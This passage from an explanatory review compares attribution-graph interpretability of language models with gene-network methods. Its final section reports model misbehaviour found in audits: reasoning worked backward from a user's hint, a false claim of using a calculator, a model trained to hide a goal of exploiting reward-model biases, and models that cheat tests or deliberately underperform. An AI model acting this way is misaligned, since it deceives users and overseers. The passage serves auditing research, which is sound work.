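with any negative value of *a* or *c* replaced by zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, with an *a* of 0.9, but push the output in partly opposite directions, with a *c* of −0.3. An ordinary average would be 0.3, which might put them in the same group. This formula gives zero.

With standard clustering methods, 10 to 22 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. ADAG reduced this to 0.1 percent or less. But Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, so their method doesn't determine how finely to divide the graph.

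### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first posted in 2025) labels features by testing them on new prompts. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, then fixed rules classify each feature by where it is most active. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on the word "is" and looked like a feature for that word. On the new prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the method relabelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

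To test the labels, they suppressed the supernodes for one state (the source), amplified those for another (the target), and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic supernodes changed the answer to Austin in 40 cases. Supernodes that a person had made for the Dallas graph did so in 38 cases, and random features from the same layers did so in none. The comparison between automatic and handmade supernodes is limited because it covers only one annotated graph and the source supernodes were automatic in both cases.

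The success rate was 72.8 percent over all pairs of states, 77.8 percent for book authors, 41.7 percent for company founders and 18.9 percent for painters. These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of supernodes and strengths for each pair and counted a success if any of them worked. The random features had the same advantage and still did much worse. The thresholds in the rules came from pilot graphs, and nobody has measured how much different thresholds would change the groups.

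### Tests for a supernode

Analysts could make supernodes more trustworthy by grouping features before they know which claim the groups will support. Whoever does the grouping still needs to see the prompt, since the three "digital" features belong together only because the prompt asks for an acronym. Analysts could give the prompt and the features, mixed with some from unrelated graphs, to someone who hasn't seen the hypothesis or any intervention results. If many of the unrelated features end up in the "Texas" group, the label is too loose.

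Two analysts should also group the same graph separately. A simple measure of their agreement is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pairs that both analysts group together divided by the number that at least one does. Suppose one analyst groups five features as {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the other as {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Together they form six distinct pairs, and two of these, a–b and d–e, appear in both groupings, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. As in the DREAM contest, low agreement may mean that several groupings are reasonable, in which case the conclusion should not depend on just one.

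An analyst can test a supernode's label on new prompts. A "Texas" supernode from the Dallas prompt should be active on a prompt about Houston and inactive on one about Oakland. The "during" features show that individual members may not carry over to new prompts, so the analyst should write down a rule for choosing members and apply it to each new prompt before looking at the model's answer. The test prompts should not include any that were used to set the rule.

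Finally, the members of a supernode should have similar effects when the analyst perturbs them one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole supernode at once, which can hide a member that doesn't belong. Suppose suppressing three features separately changes the probability of "Austin" by −4, −3 and +2 percentage points. If the effects are additive, suppressing all three together lowers the probability by 5 points, which seems to confirm the label even though the third feature makes "Austin" less likely.

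## Testing the graph by perturbation

A module or supernode can have a convincing label and still play no part in producing the result. To check whether it does, a researcher has to change its nodes and measure the effect. Biologists have done this for thousands of genes at once. The results have often disagreed with their maps of which gene regulates which, partly because cells have backups for missing parts. Language models can compensate for missing parts too, so a feature may matter even if suppressing it changes nothing.

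### Knockouts, CRISPR interference and Perturb-seq

A knockout disables a gene permanently. CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi, leaves the gene intact but sharply reduces its transcription. It uses a version of the protein Cas9 that can't cut DNA, joined to a protein fragment that represses transcription. A short guide RNA with a matching sequence brings the pair to the target gene.

Perturb-seq applies this to many genes in one pool of cells. Sequencing shows which guide each cell received and how active its genes are. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (2022), Replogle, Saunders and colleagues targeted all 9,866 genes active in a line of human leukaemia cells. Including two smaller screens, they collected more than 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of over 100 per perturbation.

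The RNA readings also show whether the silencing worked. In the leukaemia cells, silencing reduced the target gene's activity by a median of 85.5 percent. Cells with guides that match no gene served as controls. Overall gene activity changed significantly after 2,987 of 9,608 perturbations, or 31 percent, and in 11 of the 585 control groups, or 1.9 percent. If false alarms were as frequent among the perturbations as among the controls, they would account for about 180 of the 2,987.

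More than two-thirds of the perturbations therefore had no detectable effect. Some guides worked poorly, and some genes may matter only under other conditions or have a backup. Responses also depend on the type of cell. When Replogle and colleagues compared the leukaemia cells with a line of retinal cells, the responses to silencing the same gene had a median correlation of only 0.23. The median was 0.50 between two time points in the leukaemia cells. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* reports that responses also vary between human donors. A perturbation result from one cell line is a little like an attribution graph for one prompt, and needs to be repeated in other cells before anyone generalises from it.

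### Few bound genes respond to a knockout

If a transcription factor binds next to a gene and regulates it, deleting the factor should change the gene's activity. In 2007, Hu and colleagues deleted more than 260 yeast transcription factors one at a time and compared the results with binding data for 188 of them. *Backup in gene regulatory networks explains differences between binding and knockout results* (Gitter, Siegfried and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in this comparison, only 3 percent of the genes bound by a factor changed when it was deleted, and only 3 percent of the genes that changed were bound by the deleted factor.

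Wu and Lai (2015), in *Functional redundancy of transcription factors explains why most binding targets*, repeated the count for 173 factors and 4,065 genes. They had 11,374 binding pairs and 11,986 knockout effects, and only 453 pairs were in both lists. Two random selections from the 703,245 possible pairs would share

11,374 × 11,986 / 703,245 = 194

pairs on average. The real overlap is more than twice that, so binding does carry some information about regulation. But by this rough estimate, about two in five of the matches could be coincidences. Even a gene that a factor binds, and that responds when the factor is missing, may not be one of its direct targets.

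Noise explains only a little of the mismatch between binding and response to deletion. Gitter and colleagues removed genes that changed after many different deletions, since these were probably reacting to stress. They also kept only binding sites that two related species shared. These filters raised the share of bound genes that responded, but only to 6.7 percent.

Genes that respond without being bound are easier to explain, because a deleted factor can affect them through other proteins. Gitter and colleagues accounted for 22 percent of the knockout effects when they allowed paths of up to two steps from the deleted factor to another factor that binds the gene, compared with 4.5 percent for direct binding. Longer paths accounted for more effects, but with less statistical significance. Almost any factor can reach almost any gene if the paths are long enough, so a path's existence explains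 very little. The same problem occurs in an unpruned attribution graph.

### Backup genes

Genes that don't respond to the removal of a factor that binds them are more puzzling. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* estimates that about 68 percent of yeast transcription factors arose through gene duplication. Copies of the same gene, called paralogs, often still recognise the same DNA sequences, so if one is removed, another may be able to regulate its target genes.

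Gitter and colleagues sorted the transcription factors by how closely they resembled their nearest paralog. None of the bound genes responded to the deletion of a factor with a very similar paralog, compared with more than 12 percent for factors without a similar one. Wu and Lai measured redundancy by how much a factor's recorded functions overlapped with those of another, and also found that fewer bound genes responded when redundancy was high.

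Backup is only a partial explanation, because most genes bound by a factor with no close paralog still didn't respond. *Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025) again found little overlap, using newer yeast data. *Rewriting the story about the molecules that turn genes on and off* (2025), an article from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, reports that binding near a gene is a poor predictor of regulation. Some binding probably has no effect, so RegulonDB is right not to accept binding alone as evidence.

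### Why single knockouts miss redundancy

Suppose genes A and B can both activate gene C, which normally has an activity of 10. The table shows what happens under three possible arrangements.

| | Either A or B is enough | C needs both | Each supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A removed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B removed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −10 | +10 | 0 |

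The interaction between two genes is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If either gene is enough to sustain C, each single knockout has no effect on C, and a researcher who ran only single knockouts would delete two true edges from the network. The double knockout shows that C depends on the pair.

A double knockout doesn't fully determine the wiring. C responds to the knockouts in the same way whether A activates B and B activates C, or C needs both A and B. The researcher would have to measure B after removing A to distinguish the two cases.

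Gitter and colleagues examined double knockouts of four pairs of yeast factors that they had predicted could replace each other. Data already existed for three of the pairs, and they ran the experiment for the fourth, Pdr1 and Pdr3, themselves. For two of the pairs, the table gives the share of each factor's bound genes that changed.

| Factor | Deleted alone | Deleted with its paralog |
|---|---|---|
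| Yhp1 | 0% | 8% |
| Yox1 | 1% | 9% |
| Pdr1 | 1% | 19% |
| Pdr3 | 0% | 4% (not significant) |

The other two pairs gave similar results. This is much stronger evidence for backup than the comparison between groups of factors, since each factor serves as its own control. But a double deletion removes more from the cell, so some of the extra changes could be side effects.

Transcription factors can back each other up in more than one way. Met31 and Met32 bind many of the same genes, so either can keep those genes active. Fkh1 and Fkh2 share only some of their targets, but when one is deleted, the other binds more strongly to its genes. A binding map from normal cells wouldn't show this second kind of backup, because the extra binding happens only after the deletion.

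Testing every pair of the 9,866 genes in the leukaemia screen would take nearly five billion cells, since there are about 48.7 million pairs and each would need 100 cells. Testing pairs is more manageable in yeast, and in 2016 Costanzo and colleagues measured the growth of about 23 million yeast double mutants. In a language model, the acronym graph has 55 nodes at its default pruning threshold. These form only 1,485 pairs, so a researcher could easily test them all.

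### Simple baselines for predicting perturbations

Nobody can run every experiment, so several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the effects of perturbations. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models, which are first trained on large general collections of cell data, and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. None of the seven predicted the effects of single or double perturbations better than the baselines did.

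*Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, uses simple averages as baselines. Its prediction for any new perturbation is the average activity of each gene over all perturbed cells. For a pair of genes, it averages the results of the two single perturbations. These baselines performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets, because many perturbations have effects in common, such as the stress responses that Gitter and colleagues removed from their data. A model can score well by learning these shared effects without learning what distinguishes one gene from another.

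Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple method that beat the best deep learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a different task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to several more recent benchmarks that identify measures on which foundation models do better. It holds that "the jury is still out" and that the choice of measure should depend on what the predictions are for.

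The most relevant test for people who interpret networks is in Kendiukhov (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The paper examines scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in millions of cells, with genes in place of words. Some researchers have treated the attention between two genes in these models as a regulatory edge. Kendiukhov tested whether such edges in Geneformer predict which genes respond in the data from Replogle and colleagues.

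The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that responded ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the prediction uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention between the silenced gene and the other gene | 0.70 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 |
| Variance of the other gene alone | 0.88 |
| Its variance, mean activity and dropout rate together | 0.895 |
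| Those three plus attention | 0.895 |
| Those three plus correlation | 0.893 |

The three simple measures scored between 0.81 and 0.88 when used separately, though none of them includes which gene the researchers silenced. They work because a gene whose activity varies a lot tends to change whatever happens to the cell. The edge score of 0.70 added nothing here to facts about single genes, although it was better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

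In the retinal cells, attention scored 0.75 and correlation 0.66, but variance alone did better than both, at 0.87. This result is consistent with genes regulating each other, and some kinds of edge could still help. Most responses to a knockdown may be indirect, and attention is a cruder kind of edge than the ones in an attribution graph.

Kendiukhov also disabled the attention heads that best matched known regulation. Disabling the top 50 had no significant effect on the prediction score, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. Separate checks confirmed that the interventions changed the model's internal activity. Some other tests are less informative than they look. Disabling all the heads in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, which is also the score of the attention edges in layer 13. If the score came from that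 layer's attention, disabling later components could not have changed it.

### A missing baseline in a feature graph

Graphs of features need baselines just as much. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) suppressed 120 features of Geneformer one at a time and recorded which later features changed. These features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a model's activity at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input.

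The paper compares the changed features to the targets in a separate co-activation graph, which links features that are active together. Between 91 and 95 percent of the changed features were also targets in that graph, which the paper takes as validation of both methods. But the co-activation graph includes nearly all of the 4,608 features in each layer.

| Layers | Share of all features that are co-activation targets | Share of changed features that are co-activation targets |
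|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

A random selection of features would have agreed with the co-activation graph almost as well, so the overlap is not evidence that either graph is right.

The paper also compared the model's predictions with real CRISPRi experiments, and the model predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4 percent of the time. That is little better than chance if increases and decreases are about equally common. The circuits may still describe Geneformer correctly, but suppressing a feature only tests a claim about the model, so checking whether the model is right about biology requires experiments on cells.

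### Suppressing and amplifying features

To change a feature in a language model, Ameisen and colleagues multiply its activation by a factor *M* and adjust the real model's MLP outputs to match:

new output = old output + (*M* − 1) × *a* × **d**

where *a* is the feature's original activation and **d** is the direction in which the feature writes at that layer. An *M* of 0 removes the feature, and an *M* above 1 amplifies it. For a feature that was inactive, the researcher has to choose a new activation directly.

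They often use an *M* of −1, which reverses the feature and changes it twice as much as removing it would. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer meaningfully. They suspect that even a correctly identified feature captures only part of the mechanism, so a larger change is needed to make up for the rest. CRISPRi has no equivalent of a negative *M*, since a gene can't have negative activity. The median knockdown in the leukaemia cells corresponds to an *M* of about 0.15.

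A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes the intervention harder. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the activity in layer 3 is partly a result of the activity in layer 2. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and adding the feature's own change there would count part of the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching:

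1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range.
3. Hold the outputs in the range at those values, so that changes there can't set off further changes within the range.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure the later features and the output.

The range of layers held fixed affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range extends past those layers, the later features can't pass the change on, so the measured effect shrinks. A small effect could therefore mean that the feature is unimportant or that the researcher held too many layers fixed.

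Attention patterns also stay at their values from the normal run, as they do in the graph, so the test covers the same kinds of influence. But with attention frozen, a direct edge from one feature to another is a fixed linear effect, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. Confirmation is guaranteed if the researcher applies the change right up to the target's layer. The real test is whether the effect continues past the first edge. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B but might not lower C.

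### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a change to the replacement model has the same effect as the same change to the real one. Ameisen and colleagues tested it in case studies and with broader measurements.

In the case studies, perturbations usually changed the output in the predicted direction but did not always produce the predicted answer. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking the 98 result too literally.

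For a broader test, they suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. This is good evidence that graph influence helps predict where interventions will matter.

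However, the figure ignores signs, so a feature that rose when it should have fallen would count as a success. Some of the pairs have strong direct edges, and frozen attention makes those pairs almost certain to pass. The comparison also has no baseline like the variance of a gene. Some features may lose activation no matter which earlier feature the researcher suppresses, and a prediction based only on that tendency might already correlate well with the results.

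To test this, a researcher could predict the effect of A on C from the average effect of all the other features on C. If C usually loses 30 percent of its activation when an earlier feature is removed, the baseline prediction is a 30 percent loss. Graph influence is informative about the edge from A to C only if it predicts the effect better than this baseline.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the internal activity of the two models changed after the same intervention. They measured agreement in direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever size of change the replacement model predicts, so most of the error at this layer comes from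 the direction.

The agreement then gets worse with every layer. The direction of the change becomes less accurate gradually, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the replacement model's frozen scaling factors cause much of the error in size.

*Mapping functional transcription factor networks from gene expression data* reports that the response to a changed transcription factor is strongest in its direct targets and quickly fades beyond them. Biologists can use this to distinguish direct from indirect targets. Errors in the replacement model don't necessarily fade in the same way, because small errors in one layer can cause larger ones in the next. Claims about features one or two layers apart are therefore more trustworthy than claims about a path through the whole model, unless the researcher has tested that path.

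The successful case studies are also easier tests than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole supernodes, tried several layer ranges, and reported the one with the largest effect. Selecting the largest result inflates the reported effect. If ten ranges had independent, normally distributed effects averaging zero, the largest would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero on average. Neighbouring ranges have similar effects, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but measuring it would require applying the same search to control features.

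### Self-repair in language models

Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when other parts of a model make up for a disabled part. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output in the indirect object task. When they disabled those heads, other heads that had previously contributed little took over much of the copying. As with Yhp1 and Yox1, disabling one set alone made it look much less important than it was.

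Some self-repair can come from the way a model rescales its residual stream, without any backup component. Suppose that two contributions at right angles, of sizes 3 and 4, both support the answer. Their combined size is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the model divides by this size before the next step. If the answer's score is the sum of the rescaled contributions, it is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4. If the divisor stayed at 5, removing the contribution of 3 would lower the score by 0.6. But the divisor falls to 4, so the other contribution becomes 4/4 = 1 and the score falls by only 0.4, a third less than expected.

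Ameisen and colleagues mention that features inactive in the normal run could respond to a suppression and dampen its effect. An attribution graph doesn't include those features, so it can't predict their response. Freezing attention may also hide backups that depend on a head attending to a different token when something is missing.

A backup should be easier to find in a model than in a cell. Replogle and colleagues measured most of their leukaemia cells eight days after introducing the guides, which gave the cells time for many secondary changes. A language model's weights stay the same during the test, so any compensation has to happen within a single run. The researcher can make a short list of the features that became more active after the suppression, then start by suppressing each one together with the original feature.

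### A protocol for testing an attribution graph

The Dallas prompt is a useful example because Haiku seems to use two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from Dallas. Before intervening, the researcher should write down which features to suppress, at which layers and strengths, and how much "Austin" should change. The researcher should also predict the effect on at least one later feature that the suppressed feature affects only through another feature, since predictions about direct edges are almost certain to pass.

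Control features should come from the same layers and token positions as the tested feature, have similar activations, and change the residual stream by a similar amount. CIRCUS's puzzling result for matched nodes suggests checking how closely the controls match. If the researcher searches for the best layer range for "Texas", they should run the same search for each control. Replogle and colleagues could estimate their false alarms because they had 585 controls. A single control feature would be far less informative.

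Controls can also test whether the graph was worth making. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used transcoder graphs to study image generators, including their tendency to give an object its usual colour. With an equal number of interventions, intervening on features chosen from a graph corrected this tendency more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen for being active at the same time. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph because it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because the intervention later worked.

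A person judging the result shouldn't know which output came from the intervention. In ten of the experiments by Mazur and colleagues, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which was which and answered one question by choosing from a fixed set of labels. Researchers could do the same for long text answers, where readers can easily see a predicted change that isn't there.

Testing a perturbation at several strengths is better than testing it at one. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say _A" supernode had a minor effect at an *M* of −1 but a clear effect at −5. That supernode contained only one feature, whereas "say D_" had six. But an *M* of −5 is six times as large a change as removing the feature, and it may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Results at 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −5 would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at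 extreme values. The controls should use the same strengths.

For paired perturbations on the Dallas prompt, the researcher needs to separate the two routes. Suppressing "Dallas" would normally weaken "Texas" as well, so the test of the direct route should suppress "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its usual activation. The full set is then:

- suppress "Texas" alone
- suppress "Dallas" and hold "Texas" at its usual level
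- suppress both

The researcher should measure the effects in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, the correct one leads by 6 logits, and each of two routes supplies 3 of them. Removing either route reduces the lead by 3 logits and removing both reduces it by 6, so the effects add and the interaction is zero. The probability of the correct answer is 99.8 percent with both routes, 95.3 percent with one and 50 percent with neither. Removing either route therefore lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by almost 50, which looks like strong redundancy.

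Researchers should then compare the measured effects with simple predictions, such as those based on each feature's activation, the average response of the later feature, or the sum of the two single effects. If the graph predicts the effects no better than these do, the interventions may have found important features, but they haven't provided evidence for the edges between them.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the main tests with attention free to change. Suppose that suppressing the "Texas" feature lowers the score for "Austin" by 3 logits with attention frozen but by only 1 with attention free. Changes in attention have made up for most of the loss, and the next step is to find the heads responsible. If the loss is instead 1 logit with attention frozen and 3 with it free, most of the feature's influence works through attention, and most of the mechanism is missing from the graph.

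## Using the graph to audit a model's goals and reasoning

Even after perturbations have confirmed part of an attribution graph, an auditor has to decide what the result proves. Auditors may want to know:

- how the model produced a particular answer
- whether the reasoning that the model wrote down matches the way it reached the answer
- what the model tends to do in general, including any goals it pursues

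A single graph is direct evidence only about how the model produced one token of one answer. To judge the model's written reasoning, the auditor also has to read it and compare it with the graph. A claim about goals needs evidence from many prompts, because a goal should explain what a model does in situations that have little else in common.

A model's written reasoning needs checking because there is no specific reason why it must reflect the model's true process, as Anthropic points out in a post on reasoning models. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It claims only that Opus 4.6 probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without mentioning it in the text. In one test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not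 make the model worse at mathematics, so the exact wording apparently contained no hidden code. But a model can still leave out reasoning short enough to fit into the computation of a single token, and an attribution graph can show this kind of reasoning.

### Arithmetic worked backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. They also told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4.

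In the attribution graph, features for the user's 4 and for the number 5 led to features for dividing by 5, then to a feature group for "4 / 5 → 0.8", and then to features for saying "8". Some of the input about the 5 came from Haiku's own text, which had mentioned the coming multiplication. Haiku had worked backward from the answer the user expected to what the cosine would have to be.

The answer of 0.8 is not enough to show this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755 and a model that had honestly estimated it to one decimal place would also have written 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues had better evidence. When they suppressed any of the feature groups in the path, the later groups became less active, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku consistently produced reasoning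 that ended at the new suggestion. When a similar problem used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, Haiku reached the correct value whatever the user suggested.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the cosine problem without a hint. Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The claim about the calculator is certainly false, but it's less certain that Haiku guessed, because the graph is incomplete. The researchers accept that Haiku may have done some calculation they couldn't see.

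The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and they say the case doesn't simulate an audit that starts without one. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention. The researchers suggest that features related to sycophancy might be involved. Until someone tests that, the evidence supports the claim that Haiku used the hint, but not that it was trying to please the user.

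### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Haiku to pursue a hidden goal involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They gave Haiku fictional documents about an Oxford study that had found biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Haiku also began to exploit biases that appeared in the documents but not in this later training. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

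Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for this model. In ordinary text, one feature responded almost only to mentions of the fictional study or its biases. It was also active on all of a set of 100 short dialogues between a human and an assistant, whatever their subject. When the researchers removed the dialogue format, it was active on only one of the texts. Five related features were each active on 19 to 100 of the dialogues and on at most three of the plain texts.

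The researchers then made graphs for three answers that showed the biases, and suppressed the bias features in each case.

| Behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Normal result | Result after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 if they see a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
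| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The soup graph is the least clear, because the path through the bias features was weak and general recipe features promoted "chocolate" much more strongly by other routes. An auditor who made only this graph could easily conclude that the model had a strange habit with recipes. The evidence for a goal comes from combining the 100 dialogues, several unrelated behaviours and the biases that training had never rewarded.

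The researchers also knew the goal before they started. They had trained the transcoder on text that included the fictional documents, which made it more likely to learn a feature for the study. A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but it wouldn't know which of many millions of documents mattered. Anthropic researchers who later built a similar model also found a feature for exploiting these biases. They were unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors discover the goal, because they had not tested it with people who didn't already know the goal.

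### Auditing games

An auditing game tests that. One group gives a model a hidden behaviour, and others try to find it without being told what it is. In a game run by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues had tried hard to make the goal difficult to find, so this is strong evidence that a blind audit can work. But the game involved one model and four teams, and the result reflects everything the teams did, so it doesn't show how much an attribution graph would add. In another 2025 game, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

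People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

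| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

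Tools that examine or change the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders, which supply features much like a transcoder's, gave little benefit overall, though they helped a great deal on some models. For example, one model argued against AI regulation when someone mentioned particular legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with automatically written prompts.

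In another case, the autoencoder found the right evidence, but the agent didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. One of the features represented the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same could happen with a graph of hundreds of nodes, since somebody has to form a hypothesis from it.

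Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test attribution graphs, so their results are a reason for caution but don't settle whether graphs are useful for auditing. A more capable agent might also make better use of internal evidence. Testing the graphs would be feasible because the method is no longer confined to one company. Researchers from several laboratories, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed work on it together in 2025 in *The Circuits Research Landscape*.

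Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Anthropic describes an exercise that could, in which a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. In an earlier exercise, a brief review found highly concerning behaviour in four misaligned models and some concerning behaviour in the four comparison models. Without the comparison models, a reader could not have told how much of the bad behaviour came from the deliberate misalignment.

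### An attribution graph in a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran, includes a case in which an attribution graph made intentional deception seem less likely. A software tool had returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

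The graph showed two competing routes to the number. One led from a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The stronger one led from a feature for "ends in 91" on the user's question, where the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Anthropic concludes that the model reported 491 because it attended to its own earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

That explains where the number came from, but the model's statement about the tool was false. Deception features became active after the model wrote that statement. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and it described a deceptive response in progress. When they had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as whether the output was really 491. Anthropic therefore thinks the model recognised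 the discrepancy after making the statement.

This case is more like a real audit than the hidden-goal study, since the researchers began with a suspicion and the graph was evidence against it. But the system card describes no perturbation for this case. A possible test is to suppress "ends in 91" on the question and see whether the model then reports 492.

### Condition-specific and differential networks

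Biologists also had to learn that a network from one condition can be a poor guide to others. In 2004, Nicholas Luscombe, Madan Babu, Mark Gerstein and colleagues combined a map of known yeast regulation with gene activity data from several conditions, to see which edges the cells used in each. According to *Rewiring the cell*, a news article about the study, a change of condition replaced half of the active edges. Only 66 of 2,476 edges, or 2.7 percent, were used in four or more conditions.

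A condition-specific network contains the edges that are active in one condition. *Diffany*, which describes software for building differential networks, explains that these contain only the edges that change between conditions. Many of the best-studied differential networks compare genetic interactions, which double knockouts measure. *Differential analysis of high-throughput quantitative genetic interaction data* describes a comparison of yeast grown with and without a chemical that damages DNA. The difference between the two sets of interaction scores identified interactions related to DNA repair better than either set alone.

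The simplest way to compare networks, applying a cutoff to each and comparing the lists of edges, can greatly exaggerate their differences, because an edge just above the cutoff in one condition and just below it in the other looks like a change. Two papers show the effect on what appears to be the same yeast experiment. *Identification of ncRNAs as potential therapeutic targets in multiple sclerosis* reports that 2,050 of 3,126 interactions, or 66 percent, were present in only one condition, and calls this massive rewiring. *Functional Analysis and Characterization of Differential Coexpression Networks* reports 873 interactions whose strength differed significantly between the conditions. Even if all 873 were among the 2,050, more than half of the apparent changes would not be significant differences in strength.

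A cutoff can also hide a real change. *A powerful score-based statistical test for group difference in weighted biological networks* gives the example of two genes with a correlation of 0.9 in patients and 0.5 in healthy people. With a cutoff below 0.5, both groups have the edge, and the graph no longer shows the difference.

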